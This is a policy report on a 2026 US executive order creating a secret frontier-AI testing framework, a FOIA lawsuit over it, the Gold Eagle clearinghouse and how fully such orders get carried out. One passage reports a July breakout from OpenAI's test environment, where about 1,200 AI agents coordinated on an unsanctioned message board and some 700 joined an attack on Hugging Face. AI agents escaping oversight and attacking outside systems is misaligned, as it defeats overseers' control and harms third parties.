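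Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone can ask a federal agency for its records. The agency may withhold only what falls under one of nine exemptions, and it must release any non-exempt part it can reasonably separate from the rest. Three days after the company briefing, the nonprofit Protect Democracy sent requests to ONCD, the White House science office, BIS and the Treasury. It asked for the framework's text, the names of the companies taking part and the legal authority for the framework. It also asked for the terms, participants and legal basis of Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws.

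In *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany*, El-Mallawany (2026) describes for the court the agencies' first responses to Protect Democracy's requests. ONCD wrote that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources". The science office could not accept a request sent as an attachment and asked Protect Democracy to paste the text into an email. BIS and the Treasury had not acknowledged the requests by 1 September.

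Protect Democracy sued that day in the federal district court in Washington (*Protect Democracy Project v. Office of the National Cyber Director*, No. 1:26-cv-03064). The ordinary deadline of 20 working days had not passed, so the group asked the court to enforce its request for faster treatment, which agencies must decide on within ten days. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) accepts that the benchmark and threshold are classified and does not ask for them. The group wants "the unclassified procedural and contractual architecture". Its case page, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), lists supporting declarations from several people, including California state senator Josh Becker and Tech Policy Press editor Justin Hendrix.

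The suit did speed up the release of records. By mid-September the science office had produced 132 pages, almost entirely redacted. The AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) writes in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that he learned from them only that Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions. On 15 September the two sides filed a joint status report in which Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four kinds of record: the framework, the terms Gold Eagle gave to AI companies, documents identifying trusted partners, and records of the legal authority for both schemes.

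ONCD answered for all four agencies on Friday 30 October and withheld everything. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the administration had struck an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. The refusal may not have broken that agreement. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lawyer, had told Marcus to expect a deal on a production schedule, and a schedule would not normally stop an agency from claiming exemptions.

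ONCD's letter came with a "Vaughn index", a list that describes each withheld record and the reason for withholding it, so that the requester and the judge have something to argue about. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the 30 records, which total 60 pages:

- a seven-page Word document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July;
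- a seven-page draft of the executive order, dated 24 May, with discussion of legal authorities between ONCD and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel;
- 28 emails and letters to AI laboratories, 46 pages in all, identifying trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model.

The index is more informative than the 132 redacted pages. The emails and letters run from 25 June to 17 September, so officials and laboratories were still corresponding about cleared partners almost seven weeks after the date on the framework. This is the best public evidence that the partner stage operates in some form. It is also hard to reconcile with the White House's statement in July that companies alone decide the scope of their releases. But most of the records could concern the GPT-5.6 preview in June and July, before the framework existed. The NSA had not yet set a threshold then, so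 the government cannot be using "covered model" in its strict legal sense throughout.

The government pointed only to the draft order from May, written nine days before the signing, for the legal authority behind the framework and Gold Eagle. If the government's search was thorough, no lawyer wrote a separate analysis of the framework after the agencies designed it. Bot Mutiny also found no record in the index that was described as terms for joining Gold Eagle. The clearinghouse may not have given companies any written terms, or the agencies may have missed them in the search.

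Protect Democracy got its refusal 84 days after asking, which was quick by current standards. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*, a simple request to the Department of Education took an average of 171 days, and the government's backlog reached a record high in the 2025 fiscal year. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions by early November. A judge can read withheld records in private before deciding, which would not take long for a seven-page framework.

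### What is known about the framework

Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from people who attended the August briefing or heard about it. These sources had reason to be accurate with reporters they deal with often, but several outlets may have relied on the same ones. The table shows how strongly the evidence supports each reported feature.

| Reported feature | Evidence | How firm |
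|---|---|---|
| Seven pages, dated 31 July | The government's own index, as summarised by Bot Mutiny | Firm |
| Closed models only | Several outlets, from unnamed people | Fairly firm for early August; officials were reportedly reconsidering by mid-August |
| Covers "state-of-the-art" models with national security risks, without defining either | Axios and Nolan, from unnamed people | Fairly firm |
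| Developers submit models close to launch | Press reports from unnamed people | Plausible, and consistent with the position in July |
| A/B testing may continue | Politico, relayed by Campus Technology | One report, on a draft |
| A mixture of officials reviews models, with no single agency in charge | Nolan | Tentative |
| Criteria for trusted partners | None | Unknown |
| What follows a bad result | None | Unknown |

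The number of companies that have joined is also uncertain. Nolan reports that those at the briefing agreed to the arrangement, but no list of participants is public. *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, an article on the AI Now Institute's site, names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia as companies that would know the details, but they may not have accepted the terms.

Although the framework was finished, Campus Technology reported on 12 August that the White House was still deciding what NIST and CISA would do in the evaluations, and that its science office was still working on testing standards. At seven pages, the framework probably leaves much of this to be worked out elsewhere, so even the full text might not explain how the tests work.

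### Do the reasons for secrecy hold up?

The administration did not publicly defend its August decision. The exemptions it claimed in October are the closest it has come to giving reasons, and they roughly match three common arguments against disclosure: it would help attackers, it would expose companies' secrets, and officials need room to change their minds.

The risk of helping attackers is a good reason to withhold the benchmark's tasks, but a much weaker reason to withhold the framework. A few sentences in the framework might be sensitive, such as any about where officials store a model that foreign spies would like to steal, but officials could redact them. ONCD says it cannot release any part of the framework's seven pages, although they presumably include a description of which models are covered and a fair amount of ordinary contract language.

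ONCD relied partly on Exemption 1, which protects properly classified records, and warned of "grave damage to national security". But in August the official who spoke to Axios implied that the framework was unclassified, and company staff heard about its contents the next day. The official may have been wrong, only part of the document may be classified, or officials may have classified it later. Barack Obama's 2009 order on classification allows officials to classify a record after a FOIA request for it has arrived, but only one document at a time and under a senior official's direction.

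The government also cited the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 as a law that forbids disclosure. The act protects cyber threat information from FOIA when companies share it with the government. Officials gave the framework to companies, so that protection doesn't seem to fit it. A judge might be more willing to apply it to the trusted-partner emails, because ONCD says the names came from confidential customer lists that companies gave it for national security purposes.

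The danger of publishing test results depends on timing. If officials find that an unreleased model can break into hospital systems while the developer is still working on its safeguards, announcing this would tell criminals what to look for. Once the model is on sale and the developer has fixed what it can, a score reveals little about how to carry out an attack. CAISI's own practice supports publication at that stage. It publicly reported that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow help with exploits, although anyone can download that model and nobody can recall it.

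The best argument for withholding results before a launch is that a report could reveal trade secrets to competitors, such as a product's abilities and release date. This argument also weakens after the launch, when developers publish many test scores themselves. It doesn't apply to the benchmark, which belongs to the government. The government evidently doesn't think it applies to the framework either, since in the index ONCD claimed the exemption for confidential business information only for the trusted-partner records.

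Companies normally keep their customer lists private. But if the index describes the emails correctly, a customer's status as a trusted partner also depends on officials. The government could publish the criteria without naming anyone, or ask the partners whether they mind being named, as some would probably welcome the publicity.

Officials can reasonably ask for some freedom to adjust the framework. They wrote it in sixty days, about a technology that changes every few months, and publishing an early version might make it awkward to correct. By mid-August they were reportedly already reconsidering the exemption for open models. However, NIST publishes drafts and revises them after public comment, as it is doing with its guidance on uplift, and the White House could do the same with numbered versions of the framework.

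ONCD made this argument by claiming Exemption 5 for the framework and the May draft. The exemption protects internal advice, including a president's communications with advisers. The May draft is a typical example, since officials need to be able to discuss an order frankly before the president signs it. Withholding the framework is harder for the government to defend. The Supreme Court held in *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975) that the exemption does not cover final decisions that serve as an agency's working law, and in *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users Protective Association* (2001) that papers exchanged with outside parties pursuing their own interests are not internal. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had obvious interests at stake when they edited the draft framework.

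The government's best reply is that the protection for presidential communications is broader and can extend to final documents. The government would then have to explain how terms for software companies, which officials had already discussed with those companies, count as confidential advice to the president. Protect Democracy appears to have the better argument on the framework, but it could easily lose because courts often defer to the government when it invokes national security.

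Jake Taylor, whom El-Mallawany's declaration calls CAISI's founding director, argued in an August essay that the value of trusted, independent standards outweighs any risk from disclosing them. That seems too sweeping for the NSA's tasks. Londoño (2026) makes a more careful argument in *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, accepting that some details could help attackers but wanting to restrict only those details. Londoño would publish the definition of a covered model and the evaluation criteria. The definition should be easy to publish, but the criteria would need more care, at least if they included the exact cut-off.

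*AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, contrasts the classified American benchmark with the EU AI Act, whose criteria for sorting AI systems into risk tiers are public. The comparison is a little unfair to the NSA, since publishing legal categories doesn't reveal hacking techniques, but it shows that a government can tell companies in advance which rules apply to them.

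### Who bears the cost

Smaller developers have the most immediate complaint. Nolan found that even companies working with open-weight models did not know whether they could submit a model or what submitting one would involve. Protect Democracy adds that independent and open-source developers have no visible way to become trusted partners. Their customers also can't tell whether a supplier has early access to a better model than its competitors do. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that the rulebook won't work if only tech companies know what's in it.

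Allied governments don't know whether American companies may still show them unreleased models. Adam Conner listed this among the framework's open questions in October. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article on de facto licensing, so both pieces give one critic's view. If the framework restricts such sharing, the UK's AI Security Institute may have fewer test results on American models to publish.

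Outside evaluators can't plan their work around government tests they know nothing about. Protect Democracy's complaint gives the example of the July breakout from OpenAI's test environment. OpenAI published a 37-page report on the breakout on 26 August. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research released their own analysis the same day, based on about 1,300 transcripts. They found that roughly 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on an unsanctioned message board and that some 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Evaluators working on this problem don't know whether the government's review tests for it, so they may duplicate federal work or wrongly assume that officials are covering it.

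The comparison with OpenAI is somewhat generous to the company, which had an embarrassing public incident to explain and chose what to put in its report. But the report shows that it is possible to publish a detailed account of dangerous AI behaviour within weeks without telling readers how to reproduce it.

When results are secret, businesses that use AI also lose some of the benefit of testing. Londoño compares an evaluation to a second opinion on the developer's safety claims. If a hospital's AI system fails, the hospital needs to know whether it set the system up badly or the model had a fault that testing should have caught. A secret pass doesn't help it find out. Londoño also wonders whether a developer could still be liable for a false safety claim after the government had cleared its model.

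Investors face the risk that officials will delay a product for reasons nobody can predict. Protect Democracy notes that two leading AI companies were reportedly preparing some of the largest share offerings in history. Officials had already acted suddenly in June, when they imposed export controls on Anthropic, one of the two. American securities law requires companies selling shares to the public to disclose important risks, so a prospectus might eventually reveal something about how the framework operates, whatever happens in the FOIA case.

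The Gold Eagle clearinghouse depends on legal protections for companies that share information about cyber threats, which were due to expire on 30 September unless Congress renewed them. A senior official acknowledged at the launch in July that without renewal, "this effort is fundamentally challenged". Congress therefore had to consider renewing the protections without a public account of how the clearinghouse worked, which companies belonged to it or on what terms.

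Apart from the problem for Congress, these harms are mostly predictions by people who want the framework published. No developer has said publicly that it stayed out because it could not read the terms. The claim that secrecy invites favouritism is also unproven, although the secrecy makes it very hard to check.

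## How much of such orders is carried out

Researchers and auditors who checked whether agencies had carried out executive orders have reported success rates from 2.5% to 100%. Agencies performed better on some orders than on others, but much of the spread comes from differences in what the checkers counted as success and which records they could see.

### Four stages of carrying out a task

When officials call a task complete, they usually mean that someone has finished a document. The task may not make any difference until the document becomes public, people use it, and it changes a decision.

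Guidance on testing models for dangerous skills, for example, is finished when NIST's director approves the text, and public when NIST posts it on a website. It is in use once developers' testers follow it. It changes a decision if a developer delays a release because of a test the developer would not otherwise have run. Outsiders can check in minutes whether the guidance is public, but they may never find out whether it changed a decision.

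The stages don't always come in this order. Officials can use a document they never publish, as they may be doing with the voluntary framework, and plenty of published guidance goes unread. Presidents mostly set deadlines for the first stage, so an administration can truthfully report that it met every deadline even if little has changed.

### What the studies counted

*Executive orders are not always effective* (2014), by political scientist Joshua Kennedy, summarises a study of the years 1989 to 2011 that counted an agency as responding to an order only if it published a final regulation citing the order as part of its authority. By this strict measure, the baseline probability of a response was just under 2.5%. The full paper, Kennedy's *'Do This! Do That!' and Nothing Will Happen* (2014), draws on ten agencies.

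This does not mean that agencies ignored 39 orders out of 40. Many orders need no regulation, for instance because they set up a temporary advisory committee. It is more useful to see how the probability changes with the wording:

| What the order does | Probability of a final rule |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Just under 2.5% |
| Names the agency | About 8.5% |
| Asks for a formal rule | About 35% |
| Names the agency and asks for a rule | Over 67% |

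Even when a president told a named agency to write a rule, the agency did not issue one about a third of the time. Agencies were less responsive when their head disagreed with the president's politics. They were also less responsive when political appointees made up more of their staff. Kennedy suggests that such agencies may be less competently managed, but calls this speculation.

Trump's June 2026 order names an agency for every task but does not require any regulations. Even if the agencies carried out every task in full, Kennedy's measure would probably record no response.

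Kennedy and Rudalevige (2025), in *Implementing executive orders in the administrative state*, applied the same test to 103 orders from 1988 to 2004. Agencies were more likely to respond if the instruction was specific and they had the capacity to follow it. Central drafting by the White House mattered little by itself, but agencies with more structural protection from presidential control responded less to orders written without their involvement. This should be only a small problem in 2026, because the Treasury, the NSA and CISA all answer to cabinet secretaries whom the president can dismiss.

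*The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023), a Stanford study, split two Trump orders on AI, from 2019 and 2020, and the AI in Government Act of 2020 into 45 requirements. In late 2022, the researchers searched for any public evidence that agencies had met each one, giving agencies the benefit of the doubt where a requirement was ambiguous. They could verify that 27% had been implemented. Agencies had missed the deadline on another 16%, and the researchers could not tell whether agencies had met the remaining 58%.

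Agencies delivered some of the work very late. The White House budget office, OMB, issued its memo on regulating AI about 16 months after the deadline. The memo told agencies to publish plans for the AI they regulated, but only five of the 41 agencies that the researchers thought it covered had done so. One of those five plans, from the Department of Energy, had "None" written in every section.

Agencies had no clear list of which of them needed a plan. Lawrence and colleagues asked a member of the committee responsible for deciding which agencies were covered, but got no answer. They blame the failure to carry out orders fully on such vague instructions and on a shortage of expertise, staff and committed leaders.

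The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, has reported much higher rates. In September 2024 it examined 13 tasks on managing AI and hiring people to work with it from Biden's AI order, and found that agencies had fully completed them all. In April 2024 it reported that agencies had fully completed 49 of 55 leadership and oversight tasks in Biden's 2021 cybersecurity order, and partly completed five more.

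GAO can ask agencies for internal records, so it can confirm work that the Stanford team would have had to mark as unknown. Most of the 13 tasks it reviewed were also ones an agency can finish without outside help. The results were worse when GAO looked at the quality of the work. In December 2023 it found that 20 of 23 agencies had submitted lists of how they used AI, as the 2020 order required, but only five lists were comprehensive.

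### The record of the 2023 order

In October 2024, a year after Biden's order, the White House announced that agencies had completed all of the more than 100 tasks due by then, on schedule. Stanford researchers had divided the order into 150 requirements and were following them in a public tracker. When they checked the first 90 days, they found fast progress and more openness than under the earlier orders, but they could not confirm from public evidence everything the White House had declared complete.

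The provisions on frontier models had mixed results. NIST's guidelines were due within 270 days, by 26 July 2024. That day it published final guides to the risks of generative AI and to developing such systems securely, but it released its guidance on preventing the misuse of dual-use foundation models only as a draft. A second draft followed in January 2025, days before Trump revoked the order. The White House could count the first draft as meeting the deadline, but developers still had no final version to follow.

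Commerce had 90 days to make developers report on their most powerful models. In January 2024 the White House announced that Commerce had used the Defense Production Act to compel such reports, and Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later described a pilot survey of developers. In September 2024 BIS proposed a permanent rule that would have required quarterly reports from companies above the order's computing thresholds. The comment period closed in October, and Trump took office in January 2025 before BIS had issued a final rule. The new administration did not finish the rule, though it could have, because revoking the order left the Defense Production Act in place.

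The proposed rule on foreign customers of American cloud services ended similarly. Biden's order named the Commerce Department and asked for regulations, the combination with the highest response rate among the agencies Kennedy studied. Commerce published a proposal on time, in January 2024, but never finalised it. Commerce still complied with the order, which had asked only for a proposal, but cloud companies never came under a new duty.

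NIST also left some finished work unpublished. In August 2025 WIRED reported on a red-teaming exercise that NIST had helped run at a security conference in October 2024. Participants attacked several AI systems, including a version of Meta's Llama, and found 139 new ways to make them misbehave. They also tried NIST's risk framework and found some of its categories too poorly defined to be useful. People involved told WIRED that the report on the exercise was one of several documents that NIST held back for fear of clashing with the incoming administration. Evidence about whether guidance works is rarer than guidance, and developers did not get the evidence from this exercise.

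Some of the work lasted longer than the order. NIST's published guides remained available. Commerce's testing institute survived as CAISI, along with its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. OMB replaced Biden's rules on the government's own use of AI in April 2025 but kept the requirement that agencies have a chief AI officer. The surviving work mostly suited the new administration or rested on voluntary agreements. The mandatory reports had no final rule behind them, and the new administration did not want them.

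### The 2026 order, task by task

The Congressional Research Service lists nine tasks in Trump's June order. The table splits CISA's task in two because the evidence for its parts is so different. "Verified" means a public document or launch shows that the agency acted, "asserted" means officials say it did, and "unknown" means there is no clear public evidence either way.

| Task and lead body | Due | What is known | Mark |
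|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritise the defence of national security systems (Committee on National Security Systems) | 2 July | Trump signed a related memorandum in June; the committee's own action is not public | Unknown |
| Prioritise the defence of military systems (Department of War) | 2 July | No specific product required | Unknown |
| Issue directives to protect civilian federal systems (CISA) | 2 July | Directive issued on 10 June | Verified, early |
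| Expand AI-enabled defences and help hospitals, banks and utilities get tools (CISA) | 2 July | No clear evidence of new access | Unknown |
| Form a clearinghouse for software flaws (Treasury) | 2 July | Gold Eagle announced on 14 July | Verified, announced 12 days late |
| Look for grant money for detecting flaws with AI (OMB) | 2 July | No public finding | Unknown |
| Build the classified benchmark and set the threshold (NSA and others) | 1 August | Classified | Unknown |
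| Design the voluntary framework (Treasury, NSA and CISA) | 1 August | Officials call it final; their index lists a version dated 31 July | Asserted |
| Expand cybersecurity hiring through the US Tech Force (Office of Personnel Management) | 1 August | The role existed before the order; later growth is unclear | Unknown |
| Prioritise prosecutions of AI-assisted hacking (Attorney General) | None | No measure set | Unknown |

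Of the nine tasks with deadlines, two (22%) can be verified from the public record as carried out, and the status of six is unknown. The share is close to the 27% in the Stanford audit, but with only nine tasks, a single new document would move it by 11 points. Lawrence and colleagues also checked requirements that had been in force for almost two years or longer, so agencies had had more time to act on them.

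CISA's directive is the clearest success. *CISA to Issue Binding AI Security Directive This Week* (Daily Security Review, 2026) reports that on 4 June the agency's acting director, Nick Andersen, promised a directive implementing the order by the end of that week. CISA (2026) missed that target but issued the directive six days after his promise, three weeks ahead of the deadline. It tells civilian agencies to fix the riskiest software flaws quickly and lets them put off fixing minor ones.

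The directive updates two older ones, so officials had probably written much of it before Trump signed anything. It also took effect more slowly than it appeared to, because agencies had 180 days to meet the new repair deadlines, according to Executive Gov. That period ends about 7 December if it began on the day of issue.

Two of the unknown tasks show how related activity can look like compliance. The first is the work on national security systems. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12*, which Trump issued in June 2026, replaced older directives on those systems and set out who is responsible for them. HSToday's *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems* reports that the memorandum gives the committee and the NSA more authority, but links the change to a June 2025 cybersecurity order. The memorandum was also the president's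 action, while the 2026 order told the committee to act.

The hiring task has the same problem. Nextgov/FCW's *OPM seeks cybersecurity talent to join Tech Force* (2026) reports that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) announced a Tech Force role for cybersecurity specialists in April, two months before the order told OPM to expand that kind of hiring. A related campaign, described in OPM's *War Force to Recruit Top Engineers to Enhance American Military Technological Dominance*, took applications until 10 July but sought engineers to work with military units. Neither announcement establishes that OPM expanded its cybersecurity hiring after 2 June.

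The government's own list of withheld records includes the voluntary framework and emails about trusted partners, which is better evidence for the framework than an anonymous official's word. Outsiders cannot read the framework or confirm that any model has gone through it, so it has completed the first of the four stages and perhaps part of the third. The benchmark is harder to judge. Officials who had finished the framework presumably had some idea of the threshold, but they have not said publicly that the NSA set it.

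### Gold Eagle

The clearinghouse is the part of the order with the most visible administrative structure. It addresses duplicate reports of software flaws, a problem that Mythos made urgent. When several AI systems find the same flaw in the same week, the volunteers who maintain the software have to sort through the duplicates before they can fix anything.

The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports the intended process, as officials described it at the launch. Companies, open-source projects and agencies submit flaws through a platform that Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute helped to build. Gold Eagle's staff check that the flaws are real and remove duplicates, then engineers from industry and government decide which to repair first. Finally, the clearinghouse distributes the information to those who need it. This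 step was still being built in July, because a leaked list of unrepaired flaws would help attackers.

The White House (2026) stated that Gold Eagle had "already begun to intake and prioritize" flaws, using agencies' existing authorities and resources. It did not say how many flaws Gold Eagle had received or how many companies had fixed. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that the administration had not said who would run daily operations, how it would protect sensitive data, or how the scheme fitted with CISA's existing programmes. The Record places Gold Eagle in the Treasury, which only partly settles who runs it. The clearinghouse has no power to make companies fix flaws.

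*CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that CISA and the Treasury added a tool in mid-August that spots duplicate reports and helps validate flaws. Experts told Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, that officials' claims were overblown, though the programme could help organisations decide which flaws to patch first. Even that would be useful to a small utility with one IT employee and hundreds of updates to install.

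Gold Eagle also relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, whose liability protections for companies have repeatedly needed extending. They lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025, according to Protect Democracy's complaint, and Congress then extended them twice, the second time to 30 September 2026. A stopgap funding bill extended them again, to 11 December, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*.

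*Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 2 November that banks, utilities and other industries want the protections to run through 2035. They plan to have the renewal attached to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. But *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) described a standoff over the law that had lasted more than a year. As of early December, the protections Gold Eagle was operating under were due to expire within days.

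A lapse of the 2015 act would not close the clearinghouse, because the act shields companies that share information but does not authorise the scheme. Lawyers might advise companies to report less, though. Gold Eagle could then keep its staff and platform but gradually receive too few reports of flaws to coordinate.

### Which tasks finish and which slip

The next table applies the four stages to the best-documented products of the two orders.

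| Product | Finished? | Public? | In use? | Known to have changed a decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST guide to generative AI risks (2023 order) | Yes, on time | Yes | Voluntary; extent unclear | No |
| Guidance on misuse of foundation models (2023 order) | Drafts only by revocation | Yes | Unclear | No |
| BIS reporting rule (2023 order) | Proposal only | Yes | Never took effect; BIS ran a pilot survey | No |
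| CISA directive (2026 order) | Yes, early | Yes | Agencies had 180 days to comply | Not yet known |
| Gold Eagle (2026 order) | Launched 12 days after the deadline | Announced, without detailed terms | Yes, according to officials | Not yet known |
| Voluntary framework (2026 order) | Yes, according to officials | No | Probably in part | Not yet known |

Agencies were quickest with documents that they could issue on their own authority and that extended their existing work. NIST had published a general framework for AI risk before Biden's order, and CISA had years of experience telling federal agencies to patch their software. Both agencies had staff who knew the subject, and they didn't need any company's consent.

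The tasks that ran late usually required someone outside the government to accept a duty. BIS took more than ten months just to propose its reporting rule. Guidance on dangerous capabilities was also slow, because testers were still working out how to measure them. The 2026 order avoided most of these delays by asking for voluntary terms and a secret benchmark, but this left less for anyone to enforce or check.

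Gold Eagle is an exception to part of this pattern. It launched less than two weeks late, even though it was new, involved several departments and depended on private companies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had taken a personal interest in the problem, and bankers worried about their own systems had good reason to cooperate. Companies that submit flaws to a clearinghouse like Gold Eagle get help, which makes it easier to join than a testing scheme, where developers risk a delay by submitting a model.

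### Weighing the causes

The change of president explains the end of the 2023 order better than anything else. Trump's election stopped the reporting rule, and the prospect of his taking office reportedly kept the red-teaming study unpublished. But BIS had almost 15 months between the order and the inauguration to finish the rule. A final rule in the summer of 2024 would have been harder to discard, though Trump's BIS did rescind Biden's controls on model weights within months of their adoption. The change of president cannot explain anything about the 2026 order, which the same administration wrote and is carrying out.

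**Lack of money and staff.** Gold Eagle launched and CISA issued a directive despite a shortage of money. The shortage is more likely to limit the work that follows, such as validating thousands of flaws or testing a new model every few weeks. Staff may be the tighter constraint. Nextgov/FCW reports that the administration had pushed out more than 19,500 technology, data and cybersecurity workers before it set up the Tech Force, whose initial goal was to hire 1,000. Lawrence and colleagues and Kennedy and Rudalevige also link weak capacity to weaker results.

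**Lack of a statute.** The evidence on this cause is mixed. Without a statute, the 2026 framework has to be voluntary, and Gold Eagle has shown how much even a voluntary scheme may depend on Congress. But a statute doesn't ensure that agencies act on time. Biden's reporting rule had the Defense Production Act behind it and still failed, and the Stanford audit found that agencies met none of the four requirements with deadlines in the AI in Government Act.

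Difficulty of measurement probably delayed the guidance on misuse. It may also be holding up the NSA's benchmark, but nobody outside can tell. It does not explain why the status of some tasks in section 2 of Trump's order is unknown, such as looking through grant programmes for spare money, since OMB could publish the result of that search in a page.

Agencies competed over who would test models, but officials say they finished the framework by the deadline even with many departments involved. The rivalry may have left responsibilities unclear rather than delayed the work, since the roles of NIST and CISA were reportedly still unsettled in mid-August.

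The studies suggest that vague instructions are another cause and deserve at least as much weight. *The Limits of Presidential Influence* (Kennedy, 2017) followed three presidential directives from origin to implementation and found that agencies can have wide latitude in how they respond. Trump's order, as published in the Federal Register, gives such latitude when it tells the Secretary of War to prioritise cyber defence through "appropriate and expeditious action", which the department could satisfy with a meeting or a billion-dollar programme. More money or a friendlier successor would not make that task easier to check. CISA, by contrast, had to release directives by a set date, so anyone can see that it did.

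## Whether legislation settles the details sooner

The European Union, California and New York have all passed laws on frontier models, which helps to test two explanations for the gaps in the 2026 order. If executive orders are too weak, these laws should have filled the gaps, whereas if the subject itself is difficult, lawmakers should have left the same gaps or filled them late.

### The laws in Europe, California and New York

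The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and lawmakers added rules on general-purpose models during the negotiations. The act came into force on 1 August 2024. It presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the figure in Biden's order. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold based on its capabilities, so the rules can cover efficient models that needed less computation to train.

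Developers have to test these models themselves and reduce the risks they find. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them, may evaluate a model itself if the developer's information is inadequate or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk. Developers don't need the office's approval before releasing a model. The Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine a developer that refuses.

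The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines for another year, and developers of models already on sale have until August 2027 to comply. The act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for a code of practice explaining how developers could meet their duties, but the final text appeared on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began. Around a thousand participants contributed to the code, whereas the White House sent its draft framework to three companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three signed the European code, while Meta refused.

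Other parts of the act have fallen further behind schedule. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, by up to 16 months, largely because the technical standards were not ready. The proposal did not change the dates for frontier models.

California moved faster with a narrower law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing a stricter bill, and it took effect 94 days later. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and disclose their risk assessments when they release a new model, but state officials do not test any models. Developers must also report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services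 within 15 days.

New York's RAISE Act changed a good deal after the legislature passed it in June 2025. The original bill set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. The amendments cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million and brought much of the text into line with California's law. They also gave developers until 1 January 2027 to comply, instead of the original 90 days.

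Britain's AI Security Institute has tested models without a statute since 2023, under agreements with developers. The government promised in July 2024 to legislate on the most powerful models, but by June 2025 ministers had reportedly delayed the bill by at least a year. The institute continued testing during the delay.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
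| Threshold | 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission | 10²⁶ operations; main duties above $500 million in revenue | As in California | None in law |
| Who evaluates | Developer; the AI Office may | Developer | Developer | AI Security Institute, by agreement |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | None |
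| Adopted | June 2024 | September 2025 | December 2025, then amended | No statute |
| Duties begin | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | No duties |
| Must the government test? | No, but it may | No | No | No |

### The bills before Congress

Jay Obernolte, the California Republican behind the CAISI funding bill, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, started with a very broad proposal. Their *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is a discussion draft dated 2 June, the day Trump signed his order. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the 269-page text would make large developers publish risk frameworks and have CAISI certify private auditors, called independent verification organisations, to check on those developers. The draft would also establish CAISI in law. According to a news report carried by ArcaMax, it would authorise $100 million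 a year for the centre, ten times its 2026 budget, for three years, after which the centre's authority would end.

The draft's federal testing programme is voluntary, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Obernolte and Trahan kept the arrangement CAISI already had instead of proposing compulsory government tests. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group that thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, while the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports industry objections to its "aggressive auditing regime".

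In July the two sponsors turned the frontier provisions into a separate bill, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the 10²⁶ threshold and adds duties as developers get bigger. Any developer above the threshold must publish a report on each new model. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit of whether it follows it. A developer that reaches $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must hire a licensed assessor, who judges whether the framework is good enough and reports at least every six months.

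To meet the assessor's standard, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. There is no agreed way to measure either, so the bill leaves the hardest question to the Commerce Department and the assessors, much as Trump's order left it to the NSA. Commerce would at least have to propose its rules publicly and take comments.

Commerce may raise the threshold but cannot lower it. If better training methods let a developer build a dangerous model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, officials would need another act of Congress to cover it, even though the bill requires them to take such advances into account.

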